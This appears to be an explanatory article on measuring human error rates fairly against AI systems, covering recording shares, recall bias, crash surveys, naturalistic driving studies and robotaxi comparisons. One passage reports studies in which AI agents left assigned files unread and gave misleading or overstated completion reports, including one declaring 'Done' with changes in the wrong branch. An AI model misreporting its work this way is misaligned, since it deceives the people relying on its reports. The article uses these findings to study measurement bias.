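# How to measure human error fairly when comparing people with AI systems

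## What a human baseline measures and where it can go wrong

A human baseline is a measurement of human performance that researchers compare with an AI system's. Companies, regulators and scientists use baselines to judge whether a machine drives, diagnoses or writes better than the people who do the work now. The public often hears only that the AI makes fewer errors than people. That claim depends on two error rates, and the human one is usually harder to get. Engineers can log what a machine does, but most people work without a log and forget or excuse some of their mistakes.

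At a press briefing in May 2025, a reporter asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, about hallucination, which is when a model makes something up and presents it as true. Amodei replied, "It really depends how you measure it," and then guessed that AI models probably hallucinate less than humans do, according to BusinessGhana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. His caveat matters more than his guess, because a listener can't tell which people he had in mind, what counts as one hallucination, or whether to count per sentence, per answer or per hour. It is also unclear whether the people may look things up first, or who checks what they say.

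Filling in those blanks can reverse the answer. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, cite a study by a company whose software drafts doctors' notes from consultations. By the company's definition, 31% of the AI's notes contained hallucinations, compared with 20% of the notes that physicians wrote about the same consultations. Fox and colleagues are wary of that definition. They remark that when a standard flags a fifth of physicians' notes, the result reflects the standard as much as the product.

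The robotaxi company Waymo defines its comparison with human drivers clearly enough that critics can dispute each choice. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat through June 2026, and had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The human baseline covers all drivers in those areas. An error is any crash in which someone is hurt, regardless of fault, and errors are counted per mile. The human figure comes from police records, and Waymo's comes from crash reports it must file with the US road safety regulator.

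In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend stating the claim first and then asking what evidence would support it. They argue that evaluators often start instead from whatever data a regulator or company already collects for monitoring.

### Error rates and the share recorded

An error rate is the number of errors divided by exposure, which is the amount of activity in which an error could have happened, such as miles driven or files processed. A comparison therefore requires both errors and exposure for each side. An error count is of little use on its own, because a fleet that doubles its mileage will probably have more crashes even if its driving has improved.

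The human and AI rates also have to use the same units. In an example from Waymo, two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, which makes one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles. If a robotaxi instead drives 100 miles and hits a car from outside its fleet, that makes one crash per 100 miles. The robotaxi looks twice as dangerous, even though every vehicle whose miles were counted had one crash in 100 miles. Counting crashed vehicles for both humans and robotaxis removes the discrepancy. In real data, US police reports for 2022 cover about 5.9 million crashes but 10.5 million crashed vehicles, so the national human rate is either 1.9 crashes or 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

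Even a well-built fraction contains only the errors that somebody wrote down. The share recorded is the fraction of real errors that end up in the data. It can fall short of 100% because the data source has a reporting threshold, meaning a least serious event that its rules cover: a scratched bumper may never qualify for a police report. It can also fall short through underreporting, when an error meets the rule and still goes missing, as happens with roughly a third of US injury crashes. Either way, and leaving false alarms aside for the moment:

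**recorded rate = true rate × share recorded**

Dividing the AI's recorded rate by the human one gives the ratio that a reader of the records will see:

**observed AI-to-human ratio = true ratio × (AI's share recorded ÷ people's share recorded)**

Suppose people make 5 errors per 1,000 tasks and 40% of those errors are recorded, so 2 appear in the records. An AI makes 3 errors on the same work, and all of them are logged. In the records, the AI has 50% more errors than people, but it actually makes 40% fewer. In the formula, the true ratio of AI errors to human errors is 0.6, the ratio of the recorded shares is 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, and their product, 1.5, is the ratio in the records.

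A worse AI, whose errors nobody logs, might make 8 errors per 1,000 tasks. If its operator learns of an error only when a user complains, which happens one time in eight, the records will contain 1 error for the AI and 2 for people. The AI will appear to make half as many errors as people, although it makes 60% more.

| | Real errors per 1,000 tasks | Share recorded | Recorded errors per 1,000 tasks |
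|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5 | 40% | 2 |
| AI with a complete log | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| AI known only through complaints | 8 | 12.5% | 1 |

Complaints are a poor way to find errors. In medicine, active surveillance and checklists find substantially more side effects of treatments than passive methods do, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to pooling studies of such effects.

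The ratio of human to AI error rates will be right if both data sources record the same share of errors, even if that share is only 10%. It will be wrong if one source records every error and the other misses some. Improving the logging of the AI alone can therefore make the comparison worse.

Epidemiologists meet the same problem when they compare two groups of patients, and *Simple Sensitivity Analysis for Differential Measurement Error* (VanderWeele and Li, 2018) works out the mathematics. It calls the share of cases recorded the "sensitivity" of a measurement and lets it differ between the groups. The result can be used to calculate how large that difference would have to be to produce an observed gap where no real one exists. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or worse than human drivers, a ratio of about 0.05. If the two were equally dangerous, the share of serious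 crashes recorded would have to be only a twentieth as large for Waymo as for human drivers. That is hard to believe, because Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury. The calculation does not address whether the driving itself was comparable.

The simple formula also ignores false alarms, where a reviewer marks correct work as an error. VanderWeele and Li include a separate term for these, and when real errors are rare, false alarms can make up most of the measured errors. If an AI makes 3 errors in 1,000 tasks and a reviewer wrongly flags 1% of the other 997, the count includes about 10 false errors in addition to the 3 real ones.

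Error counts can depend heavily on the checker's instructions, as Fox and colleagues found when they audited 565 notes from three commercial AI note-takers. They had AI models review a long list of candidate errors. When told to reject any candidate it could defensibly reject, the panel upheld 9.3% of a sample. Under a lenient instruction, with the same model and evidence, it upheld 79.0%. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard. Fox and colleagues do not regard either standard as the correct one. For a human baseline, the same reviewers should therefore check the people's work and the machine's under the same instructions, preferably without knowing which is which.

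Serious errors are safer to compare than minor ones. In *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, Núñez and Matthews (2025) rank medical outcomes by how much their count depends on how closely someone is looking. Death is affected least, and complaints such as headache or fatigue are affected most. Doctors will hardly miss a second major stroke in any patient, but they will hear about more headaches from the patients they monitor closely. If the same holds for AI comparisons, the share of human errors that gets recorded and the share of AI errors that gets recorded should become more similar as the errors get worse. But severe errors are rare. Lin and colleagues point out that in driving, it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in them.

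### Three problems that recur

**Self-serving recall** lowers the measured human error rate, which tends to favour people in a comparison with AI. In five experiments with 3,190 participants, *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions* (Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues, 2020) found that people remembered being more generous than they had been, even when accurate answers earned them money. The effect vanished when they did not feel responsible, which suggests that questions without blame might get more accurate answers. These experiments tested memory of generosity rather than professional error, but *Persistent Overconfidence and Biased Memory* (Huffman, Raymond and Shvets, 2022) found a similar bias in managers, who remembered their past results too favourably even after repeatedly learning how they had performed against their peers. The bias can run in either direction. *Is safety in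 the eye of the beholder?*, a review of self-reported and observed road behaviour, includes a British study in which faster drivers understated their normal speed and slower drivers exaggerated theirs.

A comparison favors the AI system when the system's own report is used as the record of its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks, on jobs that required them to read a set of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) also found that 69.3% of unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had achieved. One agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had put its changes in the wrong branch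 of the project.

**Unrecorded near misses**, in which somebody narrowly avoids harm, also tend to favour people. A van driver who brakes just short of a cyclist leaves no record, whereas an automated car's sensors may well record the same event. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compares 1.67 AI incidents per million autonomous miles with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. It warns that the AI figure includes near misses, software anomalies and minor events that would never reach the police if a person had been driving. Its incidents also come from several jurisdictions, while its miles come from California alone. Both mismatches inflate the machine's rate. The comparison favours the machine instead when researchers film people's near misses but count only the machine's crashes, or when a human supervisor steps in before a machine's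 mistake does any damage and only damage is counted.

**Selection effects** are distortions that arise because the people, tasks or conditions in the data differ from those that the claim is about. Perfect records would not remove these distortions, because selection effects change the true rates that go into the formula. For example, Waymo's human baseline for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A machine with 3 such crashes per million miles would have them more often than Phoenix drivers but less than half as often as San Francisco drivers.

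The choice of conditions probably favours the machine more often than not, because developers tend to start where the work is easy, while the human figure often covers hard conditions as well. But a robotaxi service that operates mostly in dense city centres faces harder driving than the average motorist, so a citywide baseline is unfair to the machine. The choice of people can also bias the comparison in either direction. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, complain that AI researchers often use whichever humans are easy to get, such as graduate students, collaborators or online crowd workers. Graduate students may set the baseline too high for a claim about the general public, and bored crowd workers may set it too low for a claim about professionals.

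### Why driving supplies most of the evidence

Researchers have argued over these problems longest in road safety, partly because errors and exposure are easier to measure there. A crash leaves physical evidence, such as dents, injuries and deployed airbags, whether a person or a computer was driving, while two competent doctors can disagree about whether a sentence in a medical note is an error. Exposure can be measured in miles, and US states publish estimates of how many miles people drive. Companies disclose less about their automated cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that mileage is available for only a few operators, so it compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage, and does not establish whether people or automated cars crash more often.

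Driving also has several independent data sources, including police reports, insurance claims, household telephone surveys, and cameras that some researchers put in volunteers' cars. Since 2021, a US rule called the Standing General Order has also required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. When two sources cover the same roads, comparing them gives some idea of what the less complete one misses, though the two never match exactly. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the companies' reports with a national sample of police-reported crashes. Police would never have recorded some of the companies' crashes, so the paper runs the comparison under two definitions of a police-reportable crash, meant to give a range that contains the answer.

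A crash is an outcome that is only loosely tied to driver error. A careful driver can be hit while waiting at a red light, and someone who runs that light every night on an empty street may never appear in a crash file. To count those errors, a researcher has to ask the driver or put a camera in the car.

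## Asking drivers about their own crashes and mistakes

Asking drivers is the cheaper method, and it can capture crashes that nobody else records. In a crash-history survey, researchers ask a sample of drivers to list their crashes from a fixed period. They usually ask about mileage too, so the answers supply both errors and exposure. Maycock, Lockwood and Lester (1991), in *The accident liability of car drivers*, posted questionnaires to 30,000 British licence holders and analysed just over 18,500 replies. Drivers aged 23 or over listed every crash from the past three years, and younger drivers listed every crash since they started driving. The answers averaged 0.12 crashes per driver per year. Injury crashes reported to the police, the only kind in the national statistics, came to about 0.01 per driver per year.

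A survey counts a crash only if the driver noticed it, remembers it, dates it to the right period, thinks of it as a crash and is willing to mention it.

Drivers almost always notice a collision, but they can easily fail to notice that they nearly had one. In a simulator study at the University of Nottingham, drivers looked directly at an oncoming motorcycle on 11 occasions and could not remember it a few seconds later. If a driver like that pulls out and the rider brakes in time, the driver won't know there was a near miss to report.

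Even when people remember a crash, they may leave out its date or get it wrong. Respondents to the British survey gave no date for about a fifth of their crashes, and drivers aged 60 or over gave none for 43% of theirs. A wrong date can move a crash into or out of the period in question.

The number of crashes drivers report also depends on how a crash is defined. Maycock and colleagues asked about any injury or damage on a public road, which leaves out a scrape on a private drive. A driver who scuffs a bumper may also honestly think it wasn't an accident.

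### How much drivers forget

Maycock and colleagues had no outside record of the crashes, so they inferred forgetting from the dates drivers gave. Drivers aged 23 or over placed 44% of their dated crashes in the latest year, 33% the year before and 23% the year before that. If they had remembered every crash, each year would have had about the same number, with perhaps a few more in the earliest, when drivers had less experience. A curve fitted to the whole sample implied that drivers forget about 30% of their crashes each year, and about 18% of those with an injury.

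This method can't detect fast forgetting. If drivers forgot half of their scrapes within a week, the counts for all three years would fall by half and the pattern of dates would not change. Drivers therefore probably forget more than the curve implies.

Some groups of drivers also forget more of their crashes than others. Maycock and colleagues estimate that drivers in the higher socio-economic groups forgot 33% of their crashes a year, compared with 23% in the lower ones. Within the higher groups, those who did half their driving in the dark forgot 42%, and those who never drove in the dark forgot 20%. The report doesn't explain these differences. They complicate a human baseline because one group can look safer than another just by forgetting more crashes.

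Drivers forget near misses much faster. Chapman and Underwood (2000), in *Forgetting near-accidents*, compared what 80 drivers reported and later recalled about more than 7,000 journeys over a year. They estimate that about 80% of near misses go unreported after a delay of up to two weeks. If people notice every near miss but report only 20% of them, while a machine logs all of its own, a machine with as many near misses as people will appear to have five times as many. The gap will be larger if people fail to notice some.

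Answers also change from one occasion to the next. In *How reliable are self-report measures of mileage, violations and crashes?*, af Wåhlberg and Dorn (2015) asked 407 British drivers twice, three months apart, how many collisions they had had in the last three years. The drivers reported 131 the first time. Because the three-year period had moved on, about 11 of those should have dropped out of the second set of answers, but 45 did. The second set also included 55 collisions that the drivers hadn't reported the first time, when about 12 would have been expected.

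The second total was 139, so the overall rate hardly changed even though individual answers changed a lot. This is somewhat reassuring for a human baseline, which needs the rate for a group rather than each driver's history. But a stable total can still be too low if people forget roughly the same amount each time. The drivers were also an unusual group, because the police had caught them without a seat belt and they first answered while taking a course instead of paying a fine.

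### Forgetting and self-serving judgement

Forgetting lowers the count even when drivers are honest. Self-serving recall is a separate problem, where people forget or hide events that reflect badly on them. Chapman and Underwood's results don't fit a simple version of it, because drivers were least likely to forget near misses that were serious or for which they admitted blame. This doesn't rule out self-serving recall, however, since drivers who had already shifted the blame to someone else would not be in the group that admitted it.

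Comparisons of drivers' own reports with official records give mixed results, partly because the records differ. Smith notes in *Official driver records and self-reports as sources of accident and conviction data* that in confidential interviews most drivers report more crashes than their official files list, while a few leave out crashes that are on file. In *Accuracy of self-report of on-road crashes and traffic offences*, Ivers, Stevenson and colleagues checked the answers of 2,991 young Australian drivers against police data for the previous year and found that the drivers had reported about 85% of the crashes on record.

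By contrast, af Wåhlberg, Dorn and Kline (2011), in *The Manchester Driver Behaviour Questionnaire as predictor of road traffic accidents*, studied four samples of private and professional drivers and found more crashes in company records than in the drivers' own accounts. Both findings can be true because police never hear of many minor crashes, so a driver who mentions only half of them can still report more than the police have on file. An employer that owns the vehicle has good reason to record even minor damage.

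The same paper shows a problem with asking drivers about both their mistakes and their crashes. The Driver Behaviour Questionnaire asks people how often they commit certain errors and violations, and researchers have mainly used it to predict crashes that the same people report. In the four samples, it predicted self-reported crashes but not recorded ones. af Wåhlberg and colleagues attribute this to a bias that affects both sets of answers. Someone who readily admits to running red lights may also readily admit to a crash, so the two answers can agree even if neither has much to do with how that person drives.

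Asking drivers to judge how well they drive is even less reliable than asking them to count their crashes or mistakes. In a 1981 study, the psychologist Ola Svenson asked students in the United States and Sweden to rank their driving against the other participants'. Of the Americans, 93% put themselves in the more skilful half and 88% in the safer half. The Swedish figures were 69% and 77%.

One objection is that most drivers can be better than average. If 90 drivers out of 100 have no crash in a year and the other ten have one each, the mean is 0.1 crashes and 90 drivers have fewer than that. Svenson avoided this problem by asking drivers for their rank, since only half of a group can be in its top half. But the problem partly returns if drivers judge themselves by their crash records, because the 90 are tied for first place and have little basis for deciding which of them rank lower.

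Another objection is that drivers define skill differently. One may value patience and another quick reactions, and both may rate themselves accurately by their own standards. This explains the ratings for skill better than those for safety, which is less open to personal definition.

Both objections weaken the case that drivers are deceiving themselves, but neither makes self-ratings more useful as a baseline, because a rating like "safer than most" can't be compared with a machine's crashes per million miles.

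### The M. Davis telephone survey

Researchers also use surveys to find out how many crashes the police never record. A contractor, M. Davis and Company, produced the *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes* (2015) for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. Between December 2009 and May 2010, interviewers screened 32,734 people aged 16 or over by landline and mobile phone. They asked whether the person had ever been injured in a crash as a driver, passenger or pedestrian. They then asked anyone without a recent injury crash about crashes that had only damaged the vehicle they were in.

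People who had been in a crash in the past 12 months answered further questions about the most recent one, including whether a police officer had come to the scene and filed a report. If not, they said whether anyone else had reported it and, if no one had, why not. For 2,252 of the 2,299 crashes found in the survey, respondents knew whether the police had been told.

| Type of crash | Crashes with a known answer | Not reported to police (weighted) | 95% confidence interval |
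|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,252 | 29.3% | 26.7–31.9% |
| Vehicle damage only | 1,674 | 35.6% | 32.5–38.8% |
| Any injury to the respondent | 578 | 15.4% | 10.9–19.8% |
| Respondent injured as a pedestrian | 53 | 49.1% | 29.8–68.4% |

The unreported crashes were mostly minor. The median repair bill was $762, compared with about $2,000 for reported crashes, and about half of the respondents who had not reported a crash said the damage wasn't serious enough. Respondents said they had not reported a crash because they had no insurance, no licence or a suspended licence in only 11 of the 697 unreported crashes. NHTSA suspects that people were reluctant to admit this on the phone. For comparison, it cites research in which about 20% of fatal crashes involved at least one unlicensed driver, though fatal crashes are not typical of crashes in general.

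The survey missed many crashes. The response rate was 37.4% for the screening questions and 15.2% for the crash interviews. The sample left out people in institutions, and the questions did not cover a parked car hit while its owner was away. Someone who was injured in one crash and dented a car in another was asked only about the crash that caused the injury.

The survey also doesn't measure miles driven, so its figure of 22 unreported crashes per 1,000 drivers per year isn't directly comparable with a robotaxi's crashes per million miles.

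### Correcting records with memories

Analysts comparing human drivers with AI use figures like the survey's to correct police counts, dividing the number of recorded crashes by the share that reaches the records. If 15.4% of injury crashes go unreported, as the survey estimates, 100 recorded crashes correspond to about 118 actual ones. The total rises to about 150 under the federal estimate that roughly a third are missing.

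Analysts make this correction because police files are incomplete, but they estimate how much is missing partly from people's memories, which are incomplete too.

If people forgot reported and unreported crashes at the same rate, forgetting would not change the estimated share that goes unreported. But unreported crashes are milder, and probably easier to forget. Suppose 40 of every 100 crashes go unreported, and a year later people remember 90% of the reported ones and 60% of the unreported ones. An interviewer will hear about 54 reported crashes and 24 unreported ones, and will conclude that 31% go unreported rather than the true 40%.

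Respondents can also be wrong about whether a report exists. Researchers checked an earlier national survey, published in 1981, against police files. They found almost no reports for crashes that people had called unreported, but they also found none for about half of the crashes that people said had been reported. NHTSA notes that record systems were poor at the time, so some of those reports may have existed. Nobody repeated the search for the 2010 survey. If half of its "reported" crashes were also missing from police files, the unreported share would be about 65%, not 29%.

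Both errors lead analysts to correct too little, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. An analyst who assumes a much larger loss without evidence risks correcting too much, which biases the comparison in favor of the AI system.

### What helps

The obvious remedy for forgetting is to ask about a shorter period. The forgetting curve from the British survey gives the share of crashes that drivers will still remember:

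**share remembered = (1 − e^(−kT)) ÷ kT**

T is the length of the period in years, and k is the rate of forgetting, which is 0.36 for all crashes and 0.20 for injury crashes.

| Period asked about | All crashes remembered | Injury crashes remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 61% | 75% |
| One year | 84% | 91% |
| One month | 99% | 99% |

The figures for one month are surely too optimistic, since the curve can't show what drivers forget in the first few days. Asking about a short period also yields few crashes. At 0.12 crashes per driver per year, 10,000 drivers would report about 3,600 crashes over three years but about 100 for one month.

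Researchers can get around this by asking repeatedly. In *A case study on agreement between self-reported bicycle accidents and hospital*, Møller, Madsen and colleagues (2018) sent 6,793 people a monthly questionnaire for a year and collected reports of 694 bicycle accidents.

A shorter recall period may also explain part of the difference between two American surveys, which put the share of crashes not reported to the police at 47% in 1981 and 29% in 2010. NHTSA suggests that mobile phones have made it easier to call the police. But interviewers in the earlier survey asked about the last four months rather than the last twelve, so they may have heard about more of the minor crashes that people soon forget.

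Even two weeks is too long a recall period for near misses, so a diary works better. In a pilot study, Chapman and Underwood had drivers carry microcassette recorders and report near misses after each journey. The recordings confirmed that drivers greatly underestimate how many near misses they have when asked to recall them. A diary still leaves out near misses that the driver didn't notice or didn't bother to record.

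Anonymity probably makes drivers more willing to admit crashes. Maycock and colleagues describe a British study from the early 1970s that compared drivers' accounts with their insurance claims, using 212 questionnaires and interviews. Drivers left out about 15% of the crashes when they answered by post and about 33% when they faced an interviewer. Answering by post is more anonymous, but it also gives people time to check their papers, so the study doesn't show which made the difference.

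Linking answers to records is the strongest check, but it requires knowing who the respondents are, which makes anonymity harder to promise. When an answer and the records disagree, it can also be unclear which is wrong. In the Danish study, respondents reported 99 hospital visits, and Møller and colleagues could match 74 of them to a hospital record. Minor damage, such as a scraped door, often leaves no record, so linkage works best for serious crashes, which people remember best anyway.

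Self-reports alone therefore give a poor estimate of the human error rate, but they remain useful for studying things that police files can't show, such as why people don't report a crash. They also let researchers relate crashes to a driver's age, experience and mileage. In the British survey, a driver who covered twice the distance of another had only about a fifth more crashes, other things being equal. If that is right, the human rate per mile depends heavily on how much the people in the baseline drive. Some of the effect may come from bad mileage figures, though, since random errors in mileage make its link to crashes look weaker than it is. When af Wåhlberg and Dorn asked drivers for their monthly mileage twice, three months apart, the first answer accounted for only about half of the variation in the second.

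## Recording ordinary driving with cameras and counting near misses

With cameras, researchers don't have to rely on drivers' memories, and the car can log its mileage. In a naturalistic driving study, researchers fit cameras and sensors to participants' cars, give no instructions about how to drive, and collect recordings over months or years. The recordings also include near misses, most of which drivers soon forget. But researchers have to find these events, each a few seconds long, in thousands of hours of uneventful driving, and the number they find depends on how they search.

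### From hard braking to a near miss

*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) describes the first large study of this kind, which put recorders in 100 cars around Washington, DC. A computer in each car continuously recorded five camera views, the car's speed and acceleration, and the distance to vehicles in front and behind.

Software then searched the recordings for triggers, which are sensor readings that may indicate danger. Braking at 0.6 g or harder always counted (1 g is the acceleration of a falling object). Braking between 0.5 and 0.6 g counted only if the car was four seconds or less from hitting the vehicle ahead. Other triggers included a sharp swerve, a vehicle closing fast from behind, and the driver pressing a button.

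For each trigger, an analyst watched a 90-second clip that began a minute before it. Most clips showed nothing dangerous. An event was a crash if the car touched anything. It was a near miss, which the researchers call a "near-crash", if someone avoided a crash only by braking or steering close to the limit of what the vehicle could do. An event that involved milder evasive action was an "incident".

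Loosening the trigger that flags moments for review catches more real events but also produces more false alarms. Dingus and colleagues began with very loose settings on about a tenth of the data, then tightened them step by step and counted the real events they lost. They aimed to miss fewer than 10% of events while keeping false alarms below 30%. Ordinary drivers' braking and swerving varied too much to meet both targets, so the researchers kept the settings loose. Analysts viewed more than 110,000 flagged moments and found 10,548 valid ones.

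Changing the trigger therefore changes the count even if the driving stays the same. Suppose a driver brakes at 0.55 g behind a slowing van. The braking doesn't set off the trigger if the car is five seconds from hitting the van, but it does at three and a half seconds, and an analyst may then record a near miss. Knipling's *Naturalistic Driving Events* describes a study of truck drivers in which researchers added unintended lane departures to their list of events. This added 1,118 events to the other 1,075, roughly doubling the total.

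Dingus and colleagues also looked for a numerical definition of a near miss that would make the analysts unnecessary. They didn't find one, because the sensor readings in near misses looked almost identical to those in plenty of harmless driving.

### What the two large studies found

A second American study, SHRP 2, recorded about 3,400 drivers at six sites between 2010 and 2013. *Description of the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Database* (Hankey, Perez and McClafferty, 2016) reports the crashes and near misses, and the Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?* gives the mileage.

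| | 100-Car Study | SHRP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 241 | about 3,400 |
| Miles | about 2 million | about 35 million |
| Crashes | 82 | 1,549 |
| Near misses | 761 | 2,705 |
| Crashes per million miles | 41 | 44 |
| Near misses per million miles | 380 | 77 |
| Near misses per crash | 9.3 | 1.7 |

The Federal Highway Administration's *SHRP2 Safety Fact Sheet* gives the distance as 49.5 million miles instead. Using that figure would lower both SHRP 2 rates by 29% but would not change the number of near misses per crash.

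Drivers in the two studies crashed about equally often per mile, but the 100-Car drivers had five times as many near misses. Heavy commuter traffic around Washington may explain part of this. But the studies also searched their recordings for near misses differently, and differences in driving alone seem unlikely to produce five times the near misses with no more crashes. A machine with 150 near misses per million miles would look much safer than the 100-Car drivers but about twice as dangerous as the drivers in the other study.

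Police learned of 15 of the 82 crashes in the 100-Car Study. Up to 82% went unreported, a figure that includes crashes where the researchers didn't know whether police had been told. In the M. Davis telephone survey, 29% of crashes went unreported. Much of the gap arises because the 100-Car Study counted any contact as a crash, even a tyre clipping a kerb. Of the 69 crashes with complete data, 36 were light contacts or tyre strikes that nobody reported. Police knew of 12 of the other 33, so leaving out the lightest contacts raises the share known to police from 17% to 36%.

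### Google's cars against filmed drivers

California required companies to report every crash involving a self-driving car, however minor, while the human figures came mostly from police files. Google commissioned a study to deal with this mismatch. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, in *Automated Vehicle Crash Rate Comparison Using Naturalistic Data*, compared its cars with national records and with the SHRP 2 drivers, whose cameras also caught minor crashes. They sorted the crashes of both the Google cars and the filmed drivers by severity:

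| Level | What it includes |
|---|---|
| 1 | Injury, airbag deployment, rollover, towing or a very hard impact |
| 2 | About $1,500 or more in damage, or a fairly hard impact |
| 3 | Contact with little damage, most road departures, risky kerb strikes |
| 4 | Tyre strikes with little or no risk (left out of the analysis) |

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (2016), which carried out the study, published these rates:

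| | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| National rate from police reports | 1.9 |
| National rate with an estimate for unreported crashes | 4.2 |
| Google cars driving themselves, Levels 1 to 3 | 8.7 |
| Google cars driving themselves, Levels 1 and 2 | 3.2 |

The Google cars crashed more than four times as often as people before any adjustment, but about a quarter less often after the adjustments. The filmed drivers also had higher crash rates than the Google cars at every level of severity.

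However, the Google cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles, so a rate of 3.2 corresponds to about four crashes. A standard 95% interval for a count of four runs from about 1 to 10, or 0.8 to 7.9 crashes per million miles, and the human rate of 4.2 is well within that range. The institute acknowledged that there was too much uncertainty to be confident about the more serious crashes, but saw stronger evidence of a difference at Level 3. Virginia Tech's press release, *National crash rate for conventional vehicles higher than crash rate of self-driving* (2016), does not mention this uncertainty in its title.

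The national comparison also seems to have two mismatches that push in opposite directions. A rate of 1.9 per million miles over the nearly 3 trillion miles that Americans drove in 2013 gives about 5.6 million, which is close to the yearly number of police-reported crashes, not the number of crashed vehicles. The Google rate counts every crash that a Google car was in, so the mismatch makes people look safer, as in Waymo's example of the two cars. The human rate of 4.2 also includes an estimate for unreported crashes, which had a median repair bill of $762 in the M. Davis survey. The Google rate of 3.2 leaves out most crashes with repair bills that low, which makes the machine look safer.

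The comparison with filmed drivers avoids both problems because it uses one severity scale and follows individual cars. But Google's cars had test drivers who could take over, so some of the software's mistakes may never have become crashes.

In 2017, Eric Teoh and David Kidd of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, removed the Google cars' minor crashes from the comparison instead of estimating the human crashes that police had missed. They judged from written accounts whether each crash met the threshold for a police report, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a later study of robotaxis. Actuarial Review's *Driverless Utopia* reports that, by that standard, the Google cars crashed about a third as often as human drivers around Mountain View, California.

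Teoh and Kidd acknowledged that this equalised the reporting threshold but did not correct for underreporting, which makes people look safer than they are. The small number of crashes was also a problem. For example, if a fleet has three crashes where people would have had nine, the 95% interval for its true crash rate runs from about 7% to 97% of the human rate.

A University of Michigan study also allowed for unreported human crashes but, unlike the other two, found that the Google cars had a higher crash rate than human drivers, although the cars were rarely at fault. With so few crashes, differences in method and chance could easily account for the disagreement.

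### Can near misses stand in for crashes?

A fleet with four serious crashes might have dozens or hundreds of near misses, so its near-miss rate would be much more precise than its crash rate. The argument for using near misses is that they have the same causes as crashes, so whatever produces more near misses should also produce more crashes. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) tested this with the 100-Car data in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*.

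Near misses are more common than crashes, but the ratio varies by study. Guo and colleagues reported roughly 10 to 15 near misses per crash. In SHRP 2 there were fewer than two per crash, so counting both would give less than three times as many events as counting crashes alone.

The evidence on whether crashes and near misses share causes is mixed. Guo and colleagues couldn't test causes directly, so they compared contributing factors such as drowsiness and icy roads. Crashes had an average of 2.04 factors and near misses 2.14, and no factor appeared only in crashes. But drivers reacted to the danger in 95% of near misses and only 66% of crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, they reacted in all 377 near misses but only 5 of 14 crashes.

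Part of that difference follows from the definition, since a near miss requires somebody to take evasive action. Guo and colleagues treat the driver's reaction as a factor in how an event ends, not as a risk factor that starts it. Knipling objects that failing to react is often the error itself. In a national study of serious truck crashes, missing or faulty reactions made up 65% of the driver errors. Knipling's view is more useful for a human baseline, because a driver who never looks up makes the kind of error that an AI system is meant to prevent.

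Knipling also argues that crashes and near misses are different kinds of event. In the 100-Car data, their weather conditions match almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99), but the factors that set them off hardly match at all (0.18). The ratio of near misses to crashes also varies enormously with the type of conflict:

| Type of conflict | Crashes | Near misses | Near misses per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
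| Object or obstacle | 9 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Single vehicle | 24 | 48 | 2 |
| Vehicle behind | 12 | 70 | 6 |
| Vehicle ahead | 15 | 380 | 25 |
| Vehicle in the next lane | 1 | 115 | 115 |

Single-vehicle events, including conflicts with objects and parked cars, make up 54% of the crashes but only 7.8% of the near misses. These figures overstate the difference somewhat, because 25 of the 37 single-vehicle crashes were tyre strikes or other light contacts. Without the lightest crashes of every type, the single-vehicle share of crashes falls to 12 of 33, or 36%, which is still more than four times the share among near misses.

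Knipling's evidence from trucks comes from a comparison of 915 dangerous events filmed in trucks with a national sample of injury and fatal crashes. The truck driver took no evasive action in 1.5% of the filmed events but 44% of the crashes, and was asleep in 0.1% of the events but 3.8% of the crashes. A count of near misses among truck drivers would therefore leave out most of the danger from those who fall asleep.

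The claim that near misses predict crashes has better support, at least when comparing one driver with another. In Guo and colleagues' model, each additional near miss goes with a 23% higher crash rate. This can't hold over the whole range, since one driver had 56 near misses and four crashes, and compounding 23% that many times would multiply the crash rate by about 100,000. Knipling accepts that drivers with more near misses tend to crash more, but points out that a single habit, such as speeding, could explain most of the link.

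Guo and colleagues concluded that near misses are useful for identifying risk factors when a study has few crashes. Adding them made every estimate more precise, but made each risk factor look less dangerous than it did when only crashes were counted. They showed that this bias would disappear if the ratio of crashes to near misses were the same with and without the risk factor.

Counting near misses is a fair way to compare people with a machine only if both have a similar ratio of near misses to crashes, and there is little reason to expect that. Suppose that, over the same distance, people have 10 crashes and 100 near misses, while a machine that reacts faster has 4 crashes and 120 near misses. Adding crashes and near misses gives 110 for people and 124 for the machine, so the safer driver looks worse. A machine that often fails to react could have more crashes but fewer near misses, and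 look safer than it is.

Knipling proposes choosing the crashes of interest first and then weighting the near misses to resemble those crashes. This would make the near misses more relevant but lose much of the benefit of having so many. Just to match the share of single-vehicle events among the 100-Car crashes, each single-vehicle near miss would have to count about 14 times as much as any other near miss. The 761 near misses would then give about as much precision as 190 unweighted ones.

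### Volunteers, cameras and analysts

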